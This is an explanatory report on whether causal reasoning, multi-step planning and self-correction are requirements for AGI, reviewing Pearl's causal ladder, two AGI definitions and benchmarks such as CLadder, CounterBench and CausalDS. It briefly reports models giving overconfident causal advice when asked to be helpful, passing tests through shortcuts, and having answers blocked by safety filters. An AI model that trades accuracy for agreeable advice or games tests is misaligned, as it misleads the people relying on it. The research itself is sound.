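# Causal reasoning, multi-step planning and self-correction as requirements for artificial general intelligence

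## What the three abilities are and why they are called requirements

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches humans in all cognitive abilities, so a chess program does not qualify, however well it plays. Definitions differ in detail. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of that paper, proposed it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts this history and quotes the definition in Goertzel's book, which already includes "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control".

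Many researchers hold that no system will count as artificial general intelligence until it can reason about causes, plan several steps ahead and correct its own errors. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) notes that many formulations of general intelligence emphasize causal reasoning and long-horizon planning as well as fluent language. Researchers usually discuss self-correction as part of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own thinking. Whether the three abilities are requirements depends a good deal on what "requirement" means, and people use the word in different ways.

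Most of the current evidence comes from language models. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to answer questions and carry out tasks. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *A Tutorial on LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, the model estimates the probability of a whole text by predicting each token from the ones before it:

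P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A reasoning model is a language model given further training to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 are early examples. An agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and chooses again. Engineers turn a language model into an agent by adding a harness, the software that supplies the model's inputs, memory and tools and carries out its actions. Because the harness contributes to the results, it is harder to tell what the model itself can do. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model with the harness's contribution to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

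### One repair, three abilities

Suppose an agent does the work of a maintenance technician. A conveyor has stopped, a warning lamp is on and a fuse has blown.

The agent first has to find out why the machine stopped. This takes causal reasoning, which means working out what produces what and what would happen if something changed. The lamp comes on at every stoppage, so it is a reliable sign of one, but unscrewing the bulb will not restart the conveyor. The fuse is a better candidate, since the motor cannot turn without current. But another fault may have blown the fuse, and replacing the fuse will not fix that fault.

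Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to a goal. An agent repairing a motor must cut the power before it opens the housing, and it should check that the spare part is in stock before it takes the motor apart. Even if each step is easy, the repair can fail if the steps are done in the wrong order.

Now suppose the agent decides that the fuse was simply old and replaces it. The conveyor runs for two minutes and the new fuse blows. Self-correction is the ability to notice that the first diagnosis was wrong and find a better one, in this case a seized bearing that makes the motor draw too much current. An agent without this ability would replace the fuse again and leave the bearing unrepaired.

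The three abilities are hard to separate in practice. To order the steps, the agent must predict what each one does, which already requires causal reasoning. The second blown fuse is evidence against the diagnosis only because the diagnosis implied that a new fuse would hold. An observer who sees only a failed repair therefore cannot tell which ability was missing, and most tests of AI agents have the same problem. The blown fuse also gave the agent new information from outside. If an agent instead changes its mind after only rereading its own notes, with no new information about whether it was right, researchers call this intrinsic self-correction.

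### Who calls them requirements, and on what grounds

The best-known argument for causal reasoning comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation. Pearl's *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into three levels. Questions of association ask what one observation indicates about another, such as whether a lamp means that a conveyor has stopped. Questions of intervention ask what an action will do, such as whether the conveyor will run if someone changes a fuse. Counterfactual questions ask what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different, such as whether a motor would have survived if someone had greased the bearing a month earlier.

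Pearl's central claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. However many sales records a shop has, it cannot learn from them alone what will happen if it doubles the price of toothpaste, because customers may respond to the new price in ways the records don't show. Since the learning systems of 2018 fitted statistical patterns in observed data, Pearl concluded that they "cannot serve as the basis for strong AI". He also notes that eagles' eyesight took millions of years to evolve, while humans built eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand. He attributes the difference to a mental model of the world that people could alter in imagination.

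Observational data alone cannot settle questions about interventions. This is a result about information and holds for any machine, but it restricts only learners limited to passive observation. Pearl grants that children learn the effects of actions by playing with things, and an agent that can change a fuse and watch what happens can learn the same way. The claim that causal tools are the way to human-level performance is weaker, and Pearl himself presents it as a postulate. *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) distinguishes AGI from "Strong AI", which it defines as including consciousness. Pearl uses "strong AI" alongside "human level intelligence", but his argument does not involve consciousness, so it applies to AGI without much difficulty.

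*Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), a reply to Pearl's demand for a "mastery of causation", disputes that meeting this demand would be enough. That may well be right, but causal reasoning can still be necessary even if it is not sufficient.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who worked for years at Meta and now chairs the start-up AMI Labs, is the most prominent advocate for planning. In a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he defined a world model as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action. An agent with such a model can try out actions before taking any of them. LeCun's slides for an earlier talk, LeCun (2024), list what AI still lacks for human-level intelligence: world models, common sense, memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning. Hierarchical planning means planning at several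 levels of detail, so that "get the line running by noon" breaks down into "replace the bearing", which breaks down into particular movements of a spanner. As evidence, he compares AI with people and animals, saying that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours and that a house cat can plan complex actions. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls the term AGI a misnomer because human intelligence is itself quite specialized, and he prefers "advanced machine intelligence".

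The idea that acting well depends on predicting consequences is much older than AI. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of reality in their heads, and to Edward Tolman's finding that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers disagree about whether language models can predict consequences in this way, but neither side says that a general system could do without the ability. LeCun says that language models lack it in principle because they predict tokens, not states of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) responds that this confuses a model's interface with its internal representation. It cites networks that learned Othello or chess from lists of moves and encode the board position in their internal activations.

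The physicist David Deutsch makes the broadest case for self-correction. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) writes that "any ability based on guessing must include means of correcting one's guesses," because there are always more ways of being wrong than of being right. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, he holds that all new explanatory knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism, and that any thinking entity, biological or artificial, must produce it in fundamentally the same way. He also considers it inadequate to adjust the probabilities of existing guesses. If the technician's list contains "old fuse" and "loose wire", reweighting them will not add "seized bearing". The argument is philosophical and depends on Popper's account of knowledge. A reader who thinks that some useful knowledge is nothing more than pattern-fitting need not accept it.

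Other authors require less. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's 2023 proposal for levels of AGI, treated metacognitive capabilities as prerequisites for generality. One of their examples is knowing when to ask a human for clarification. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a general system would need to monitor whether its current approach is succeeding and switch when it is not. This is roughly what the technician agent should do after the second fuse.

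### Two attempts to define AGI by a list of abilities

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, divide general intelligence into ten faculties drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each combine several faculties. The three abilities in this report fall under different faculties. Planning is one of the executive functions, which direct behavior toward goals. Self-correction falls under metacognition, which includes error monitoring (noticing a mistake) and error correction (changing strategy to fix it). Causal reasoning appears under problem solving, as causal problem solving.

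To measure a system, the authors would give it private tasks for each faculty and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The resulting profile would show what share of those people the system outperforms on each faculty. The paper contains no scores for real systems, only three invented profiles as illustrations. The authors "hypothesize" that the ten faculties capture what a highly general and capable system needs, and they expect that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them would be unable to do some things most people can do.

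*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that has at least the breadth of cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult and is at least as good at each. It scores AI systems on ten components, worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. The components come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. On-the-spot reasoning, the component for novel problems, includes planning and adaptation, worth 1% each.

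A system must score at least 90% on two benchmarks, Natural Plan and the block-stacking problems of PlanBench, to earn the planning point. The paper's sample problem is to fit three European cities into a 14-day trip when only some pairs of cities have direct flights. The system earns the adaptation point by making fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback and must abandon it when the rule changes without warning. The paper relates this item to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games.

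| Ability | Burnell and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Causal problem solving, under problem solving | No item of its own |
| Planning | Under executive functions | Under on-the-spot reasoning, 1% |
| Self-correction | Error monitoring and error correction, under metacognition | No item of its own; adaptation (1%) comes closest |

Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4, released in 2023, at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. GPT-5 earned the point for planning but not the one for adaptation, and GPT-4 earned neither. These scores date from October 2025 and are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, but the weights remain relevant. Planning and adaptation are worth only one point each, so a system that failed at both altogether could still score 98%, and the total would not show how badly it might do at a repair. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a total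 can mislead in this way, warning that a system with 90% overall but zero for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the whole profile.

Both groups judge a system by what it achieves and don't require any particular mechanism. An agent that finds a correct order of repair by searching through possibilities gets the same credit as one that writes out its reasoning. Neither definition therefore requires Pearl's explicit causal model. The groups differ over outside help. Burnell and colleagues would evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools. Hendrycks and colleagues switch tools off for some tests and use the term "capability contortions" for cases where a strength in one area covers for a weakness in another, as when a model rereads a very long input because it cannot store memories. If the technician agent handed its scheduling to a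 separate planning program, the first group would probably credit it with planning, but the second might not.

### Three meanings of "requirement"

An ability can be a requirement simply because a definition of AGI includes it. Burnell and colleagues list causal reasoning as part of AGI, while Hendrycks and colleagues do not give it a separate place in their framework. No experiment can show either list to be false, although one may prove more useful than the other.

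An ability can also be provably necessary. The proof would be circular if the definition of general intelligence already included the ability. Two well-known definitions avoid this. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007 to measure intelligence by performance across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more, and François Chollet proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) builds on both and states the test in words, counting a property as necessary only if a system without it would fall short across some non-trivial class of domains. The test guards against mistaking an accident of being human for a requirement, which is easy to do because humans are the only general intelligence available for study. Bakshi, a practising lawyer, argues for necessity from several disciplines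 and does not prove it, but theorems proving necessity do exist for world models, under stated assumptions about the agent and its tasks.

In the last, practical sense, an ability is required if systems without it fail at work that people want done. *Position* (2026) argues for self-monitoring in this sense, as a design principle for more efficient, safer and more secure systems. LeCun's comparisons with drivers and cats are also of this kind. Such claims need measurements, and they can stop being true if a better harness supplies what the model lacks. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that cannot plan to struggle with long, multi-step tasks, but say that the link between the faculties they describe and real-world performance still needs empirical work.

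The meanings of "requirement" can lead to different conclusions about the same agent. Suppose an agent repairs unfamiliar machines as reliably as a good technician, but nobody who inspects its network can find a causal model. Burnell and colleagues would give it full marks for causal problem solving. An engineer would have no practical reason to add a causal model. Pearl would have to argue that the network already contains one in a form nobody has recognized, and he could support that claim only with a proof.

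## Answering questions about cause and effect

Pearl's three levels have a notation that makes the difference between them exact, and most tests of causal reasoning in language models build on it. Let x mean that a patient takes a drug and y that the patient recovers. An association question asks for P(y | x), the probability of recovery among patients who happened to take the drug. An intervention question asks for P(y | do(x)), where "do" marks a value that somebody sets from outside. This is the probability of recovery if someone gives the drug to every patient, including those who would not have taken it. A counterfactual question concerns a case that has already happened. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses P(y_x | x′, y′) for the probability that a patient who did not take the drug (x′) and did not recover (y′) would have recovered with it.

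### A treatment that looks harmful

Suppose half of a hospital's patients have a severe form of a disease and half a mild form. The doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. For 1,000 patients the records look like this:

| | Treated | Of whom recovered | Untreated | Of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 100 | 90 (0.9) | 400 | 320 (0.8) |
| Severe | 400 | 200 (0.5) | 100 | 40 (0.4) |
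| All | 500 | 290 (0.58) | 500 | 360 (0.72) |

Treated patients had a lower recovery rate than untreated patients, 0.58 against 0.72. But treated patients recovered more often both among mild cases and among severe cases. Their overall rate was lower because most of them were severely ill before treatment. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and confounding is the distortion that results from ignoring it.

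A causal graph shows such a situation as a set of variables with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Here the arrows run from severity to treatment, from severity to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable:

severity = f₁(U₁)

treatment = f₂(severity, U₂)

recovery = f₃(severity, treatment, U₃)

The U terms stand for chance and for everything else the model leaves out. In this example they are independent of one another, so they contain no further common cause. Replacing the equation for treatment with "treatment = yes", and keeping the other two unchanged, represents an intervention. Severity then no longer influences who gets treated, and the treated group has the same mix of mild and severe cases as the whole hospital.

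The difference between observing and intervening comes down to how one weights the two kinds of patient. With z for severity:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z | x)

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

The observed rate weights each level of severity by its share among the treated. The adjustment formula, on the lower line, uses each level's share among all patients. If the hospital treats everyone, the recovery rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. If it treats no one, the rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.60. Treatment therefore raises the recovery rate by ten percentage points.

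The adjustment formula replaces an expression containing "do" with quantities available in the records. Two facts about the graph justify this. Treatment cannot change how ill a patient was beforehand, so P(z | do(x)) equals P(z). Among equally ill patients, nothing that affects recovery also affects who gets treated, so P(y | do(x), z) equals P(y | x, z). Both steps apply the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain "do". He, Huang and colleagues (2026) state the rules in full in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* and note that they are complete, meaning that if the graph allows a derivation, the rules will yield one.

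Adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse. If the drug works by lowering blood pressure, an analyst who also adjusts for blood pressure on the day after treatment will remove part of the effect the hospital wants to know about. The choice of variables depends on the causal graph, which isn't contained in a table of numbers.

### When the records cannot settle the answer

A causal quantity is identifiable if one can compute it from the available data and the assumed causal structure. Suppose the hospital had never recorded severity. Its records would show only that 0.58 of the treated and 0.72 of the untreated recovered. The drug in the situation above helps patients, but the records would be identical if doctors tossed a coin to decide on treatment and the drug lowered the chance of recovery from 0.72 to 0.58. The effect is therefore not identifiable, and a million more records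 of the same kind would not change that. A trial that assigned treatment at random would distinguish the two situations.

Counterfactuals can remain open even after such a trial. Take a severely ill patient who got no treatment and did not recover. Would that patient have recovered with it? The hospital knows that half of severe patients recover with treatment and four in ten without, but it never sees the same patient both ways. Both of the following make-ups of ten severe patients fit those figures:

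| What would happen to the patient | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers either way | 4 | 0 |
| Recovers only with treatment | 1 | 5 |
| Recovers only without treatment | 0 | 4 |
| Does not recover either way | 5 | 1 |

In each hospital, six of the ten would not recover without treatment. Treatment would have saved one of those six in Hospital A and five in Hospital B, so the answer can be anything from 1/6 to 5/6.

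*Bell's Inequality, Causal Bounds, and Quantum Bayesian Computation* (2026) calls this quantity the probability of sufficiency. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derived the tightest possible bounds on such quantities and showed when those bounds shrink to a single number. Monotonicity, the assumption that treatment never prevents a recovery that would otherwise have happened, is enough here. It rules out everyone in the table's third row, which leaves only Hospital A and an answer of exactly 1/6. Whether a drug ever does this kind of harm is a medical question that recovery rates alone will not settle. More generally, each step up Pearl's ladder needs stronger assumptions or more data (*Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, 2025).

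So a competent causal reasoner must calculate the answer correctly when one exists and recognize when none does. The best-known test of causal reasoning in language models covers only the calculation.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

Zhijing Jin and colleagues released that test, CLadder, in 2023. It is a program that generates questions by picking a causal graph, a set of probabilities and one of ten question types spread over Pearl's three levels, then filling in a text template. In a CLadder version of the hospital example, a model would be told that severity affects both treatment and recovery, given the probabilities, and asked whether treatment increases the chance of recovery. The program computes the correct answer, always yes or no, from the same graph and numbers. Because it can produce new questions on demand, a model should not be able to pass by memorizing old ones.

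Jin and colleagues wrote that the models of the time "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions and used them to test OpenAI models from several different years. Guessing would score about 50%. Of the 2023 models, GPT-3.5 scored 55.5% and GPT-4 scored 71.0%. GPT-5.2 scored 76.3% without written reasoning and 91.7% with it, and GPT-5.5 scored 94.7% with reasoning.

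Clarke and colleagues argue that these scores are not good evidence that a system has learned causal inference, because the questions contain shortcuts. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease, ignoring the rest. This is like judging the hospital's drug by the mild patients alone, which happens to give the right verdict but doesn't adjust for anything. In questions about collider bias, the correct answer depends only on whether the wording is "affect" or "not affect".

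To test how well shortcuts work, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the question's length, a few of its probabilities and whether it contains words like "increase". The classifier scored 87% without any representation of the causal graph.

They also deleted parts of the questions. The questions have no determinate answer without the background and the description of the graph, yet removing both lowered five frontier models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed probabilities as well, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. A smaller change could have a larger effect. On one question that GPT-5.2 always answered correctly, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" made it answer wrongly almost every time.

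Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned the generator's patterns from CLadder data in their training text. That is plausible, since copies of the data are all over the internet, but outsiders cannot inspect the training text. The small loss of accuracy after the deletions does not prove that a model ignored the graph when it had one, because a reader who finds no graph in a story about illness and treatment will assume the obvious one and usually be right. The effects in many of CLadder's stories also run in a predictable direction, so a guess based on the story alone will often beat chance.

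On one type of question, deterministic counterfactuals, which ask what would have happened under fixed rules with no probabilities, the random forest scored 48.6%, no better than guessing. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.0%, so it was not using the forest's features. It may have found subtler patterns, or it may have worked out the answers. CLadder cannot distinguish these two possibilities, so a high total score on it should no longer count as evidence of formal causal reasoning.

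Scoring can also err in the other direction, by marking correct answers wrong. He and colleagues studied the causal formulas that models write for CLadder questions. Graders often compare these with a reference formula character by character, but two formulas can look different and still be equivalent under the do-calculus. Exact comparison marked 58% of the small model Mistral-7B's formulas correct, while a program that searched for a valid derivation accepted 94%. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as 88% versus 90% for one version of Llama 3.1.

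### Does success carry over to CounterBench?

A model that had learned causal reasoning, and not just patterns specific to CLadder, should also do well on a similar test written by other researchers. Clarke and colleagues used CounterBench to check this and report that all the frontier models they tested scored near chance, between 48.6% and 52.2%.

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of causes with made-up names such as "Ziklo". A typical question lists which event causes which and asks whether the last event would have occurred if the first had not. Two doctoral students trained in causal inference took four hours to answer 200 of the questions, with 97.75% accuracy.

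The claim about frontier models is narrower than it seems. All the commercial models in the comparison come from OpenAI, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and they were prompted to answer in a single word. The only others are four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, which had also done poorly on CLadder. The comparison includes no Claude, Gemini or large Chinese models. It also contains evidence against the general conclusion. After training on 4,000 CLadder questions, the four small models scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, so some of what they learned carried over. The random forest reached 79.1%, which suggests that CounterBench has shortcuts of its own.

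A score near chance does not show that a model lacks the ability to reason about cause and effect. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 52.8% with a plain prompt. They then told it to extract the causal graph, work out what the stated facts imply, make the hypothetical change, follow its consequences forward and check the result. With this procedure, GPT-4o scored 89.4% and DeepSeek-V3 91.8%. The procedure came with worked examples, so part of the gain may come from learning how the test's wording is meant to be read. In ordinary English, "X causes V" does not say whether V could also happen without X, and many answers depend on that. A misreading of this kind might explain why GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% and 52.1% even with reasoning, though the scores alone cannot confirm it. It would be strange if they could not follow a chain of causes that GPT-4o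 can follow with instructions.

CLadder's critics have shown that the test is flawed, but not that the models cannot reason causally. Showing that they cannot would require a test that can't be passed using shortcuts and that the models still fail.

### CausalDS and the option of not answering

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) comes closer to the work of a real analyst. A program first samples a structural causal model and generates a table of data from it. A language model then writes a story that fits the graph, and an automated audit checks the story against it. The agent under test receives the story and the data, but not the model behind them. It can write and run code on an isolated computer without network access, and it saves its answers to files. A grading program compares the answers with the hidden model. In many tasks, the agent sees an important variable only through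 several noisy measurements.

In one of the stories, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation increases soil erosion. The permeability of the soil, which nobody has measured, affects both the decision to irrigate and the erosion, so it confounds the effect of irrigation on erosion. The subsidy is what statisticians call an instrument, a variable that influences the outcome only through the treatment. Without further assumptions, an instrument does not identify the average effect of the treatment across the whole population.

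When the graph does not identify the quantity, the grader accepts only an abstention. It marks abstentions wrong when an answer exists, so an agent cannot score well by refusing everything. Leban and colleagues combine these decisions with other right-or-wrong tasks into a pass rate, and they compute an overall error that includes the accuracy of numerical estimates and the intervals around them. Twelve agents took a "realistic" exam of 100 tasks, modelled on the make-up of real datasets, and a hard exam of 200 tasks with noisier measurements. Each agent took each exam three times. The table gives averages for seven of the agents.

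| Model | Realistic: pass rate | Realistic: overall error | Hard: pass rate | Hard: overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.21 | 90.4% | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.27 | 73.0% | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.28 | 64.5% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 0.28 | 83.9% | 0.64 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 0.29 | 85.4% | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.35 | 65.2% | 1.14 |
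| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.56 | 69.0% | 1.42 |

GPT-6 Astra's 96.1% pass rate is high, but it covers only 34 tasks per run, about a third of the realistic exam. Astra passed 32 of them in all three runs and the other two at least once. The remaining models in the full comparison had pass rates between 59% and 77%.

On the hard exam Astra still had the best pass rate, but its intervals put it fourth in overall error, behind GLM 5.3, Claude Fable 5.1 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time, and no model achieved this. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was centered in about the right place but too narrow, so the agent had found the answer but overstated its certainty. Fable's rise from fifth place to second may partly reflect the choice of scenes, because safety filters had blocked some of its answers on the realistic exam and the hard exam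 left out scenes that triggered such a refusal.

Every model recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly, but the models differed in how well they determined what follows from it. The most common reasoning error was claiming that an effect was identifiable when it was not, usually because of an instrument. Leban and colleagues report that even models that answer nearly every identifiable question correctly abstain on only about half of the questions that have no answer. Since the stories reveal the causal structure, CausalDS does not measure whether an agent can discover that structure by experiment.

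### Causal questions in ordinary language

People who ask an AI system about causes rarely supply a graph or a table. *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests causal reasoning about 4,145 short passages of text. Each passage has three multiple-choice questions with five options each. One asks for a cause that the passage states or implies, one for the outcome of a new action, and one for what would have happened if a past event had been different. GPT-5 correctly answered 93.0% of the questions about causes, 82.2% of those about actions and 72.1% of the counterfactuals. Gemini 3 Pro scored 93.5%, 81.9% and 73.1%.

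Scores decline in Pearl's order, but the test's levels match his only loosely. Finding a cause that a passage mentions is reading comprehension, not statistical association. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026), in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, point out that "intervention" in such tests means predicting an action's outcome from a text, not changing the process that generated some data. As the hospital example suggests, a short news report also rarely contains enough information to determine what would have happened otherwise. Human reviewers checked that each answer follows from its passage, but some of the lost marks may still come from counterfactual questions that have more valid answers than the key allows. However the levels are labelled, some of the errors are real faults, because Li and colleagues found that wrong answers to the action and counterfactual questions were often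 unfaithful to the passage.

More worryingly, Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, found that four models were much less cautious about causal claims when asked for practical advice than when asked for academic scrutiny. The models were Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each was given six scenarios about companies adopting generative AI, all reporting a correlation that was too weak a basis for a causal claim, for instance because there was no control group. Okumura counted a response as cautious if it acknowledged that the evidence was insufficient, named a specific obstacle such as a confounder and proposed a further check. The models were cautious in 91.7% to 100% of cases when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 6.7% to 18.3% when it asked for practical advice on the same evidence. When the prompt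 asked for a concrete recommendation or for reasons to support one, only 1 response in 200 was cautious.

The models could evidently recognize what was wrong with the evidence. When Okumura followed up with "Please reconsider this judgment from the perspective of causal relationships", they were cautious again in 71.4% to 100% of cases. This prompt is a strong hint because it names the kind of problem to look for, and a manager who already knows to ask it has less need of the answer. The scenarios all come from one field, and the rates might differ elsewhere, but a drop of this size in all four models is hard to dismiss. It also shows a failure that CLadder does not test for, since a model may be able to do the calculation and still give advice as though a correlation were enough.

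### Are language models "causal parrots"?

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) gave the skeptics' case its name in *Causal Parrots*. They begin by asking why language models, which learn mostly by predicting text, get so many causal questions right. This is puzzling because the causal hierarchy theorem, a general version of the lesson from the hospital's missing severity column, implies that observational data do not determine the answers to causal questions without added causal assumptions.

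Zečević and colleagues answer that text often contains the causal assumptions already. A statistician with a table of altitudes and temperatures would have to infer which affects which, but an encyclopedia article states that air gets colder with altitude, and a model can learn this as a correlation between words. They call this a "loop hole" in the theorem and formalize it with a "meta" structural causal model, whose observed variables encode causal facts about another causal model. They conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting a fact from its training data, which it learned because reproducing that fact reduced training error.

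The older models they tested fit this description fairly well. GPT-3 correctly answered 45% of questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. When the links in the chain had invented names like "Quab" and "Blaong", it got all six questions wrong. GPT-4 correctly answered all the chain questions, including the six with invented names. The researchers suspected that their chain questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, which was possible because an earlier version of the paper was online. They acknowledged that proving the conjecture would require steps that are "arguably infeasible", such as identifying the meta model behind the training text.

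One reply is that their argument does not support the conclusion that language models "cannot be causal". The theorem restricts what a learner can infer without causal assumptions, and they themselves say that text is full of such assumptions. They also count a model as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right interventional fact, wherever the fact came from. Their conclusion therefore requires the further assumption that models can learn only particular facts from text. But textbooks also contain methods, and a model that has learned how to adjust for a confounder can apply the method to a hospital that nobody has written about.

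CausalDS provides evidence that some models do more than recall answers to causal questions. Its causal systems are freshly generated, so a model cannot have read the answers, and Leban and colleagues found that results were stable when they changed the story and variable names but kept the underlying task. One could still call this parroting because the method came from text, but the same would apply to a statistics student who learned adjustment from a book.

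Other skeptics think the problem is how language models work. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes retrieving familiar causal knowledge from reasoning about new cases, and argues that next-word prediction confines models to retrieval, because the order of words in a text need not match the order of causes and effects. This argument identifies a real risk but doesn't prove that models are limited to retrieval. A reasoning model can write out the causal graph before it answers, and an agent can write a program that carries out the adjustment, as the agents in CausalDS do. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) makes the milder claim that the patterns of cause and effect in text are often enough to mimic human causal reasoning. If the imitation extends to new cases, a definition of AGI based on performance gives no reason to treat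 it differently from genuine causal reasoning.

The skeptics' strongest remaining evidence concerns unfamiliar causes. According to *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026), Wu and colleagues concluded in 2023 that language models can identify known causal relations from memory but fail to infer new ones from statistical evidence. That work is old, but CausalDS does not test whether its conclusion still holds, because the stories in CausalDS reveal the causal structure.

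The parrot account may also help explain why models often fail to abstain. Zhao and colleagues report that GPT models tend to infer causal relations where there are none, and suggest that this is because writers mark causes with phrases like "lead to" but rarely state that two events are unrelated. Training text would then contain many causal claims and few refusals to make one, which could account for some of the failures to abstain in CausalDS. The parrot account explains Okumura's results less well, since the same models were cautious when prompted for scrutiny. Okumura instead suspects training that rewards helpful answers. This seems the better explanation for advice, but the experiment did not vary the training and so cannot confirm it.

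## Finding causes by experiment

Causal discovery means working out the causal graph itself, which the stories in CausalDS gave away. Observation alone often leaves the direction of an arrow open. Suppose a machine vibrates half the time and runs hot half the time. It does both 40% of the time, neither 40% of the time, and only one or the other in the remaining 20%, split equally. Vibration might heat the machine through friction, or heat might warp a shaft and make it vibrate. Both explanations fit the records exactly, because the same joint probabilities factor either way:

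P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

An engineer can test whether vibration causes heat or heat causes vibration by clamping the machine so that it cannot vibrate. If vibration causes the heat, the machine will run hot only 20% of the time, as it did in the records whenever it wasn't vibrating. If heat causes the vibration, the machine will still run hot 50% of the time. The same would happen if a common cause, such as a heavy load, produced both. To tell these last two cases apart, the engineer has to heat the machine and see whether it vibrates more often.

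With three or more variables, observation can settle the direction of some arrows. Suppose two unrelated faults can each set off an alarm. The faults are independent overall, but if the alarm is ringing and one fault is absent, the other is probably present. If there are no hidden causes, only two arrows meeting at the alarm produce this pattern. A chain A → B → C, its reverse, and a fork A ← B → C share a different pattern, in which A and C become independent once B is known. *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) explains that without interventions or further assumptions, a learner can at best narrow the answer to a class of graphs like these three. The PC algorithm, a standard method, finds that class. It starts with every pair of variables linked, removes the link between any two that are independent given some set of others, identifies where arrows must meet,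 and then fills in any directions that follow.

*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a test called Corr2Cause, in which a model reads which variables are correlated or independent and judges whether a causal claim follows. The 17 models tested did little better than chance, and models trained on the task failed when the researchers reworded the questions. Reasoning models did much better. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) reports F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a model's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. GPT-4 had scored 0.29, against 0.20 for random guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.66 with one prompt describing the PC algorithm and 0.84 when separate prompts took it through four stages. The models were following a procedure given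 to them, using evidence that others had already collected and summarized.

### Choosing the next test

An experimenter also has to collect the evidence. Psychologists study this with the blicket detector, a box that lights up when someone puts the right objects on it. Suppose there are four objects, A to D, and exactly two are "blickets". The detector may light up for either blicket alone, or it may need both. There are six possible pairs and two rules, so the experimenter begins with 12 possible explanations.

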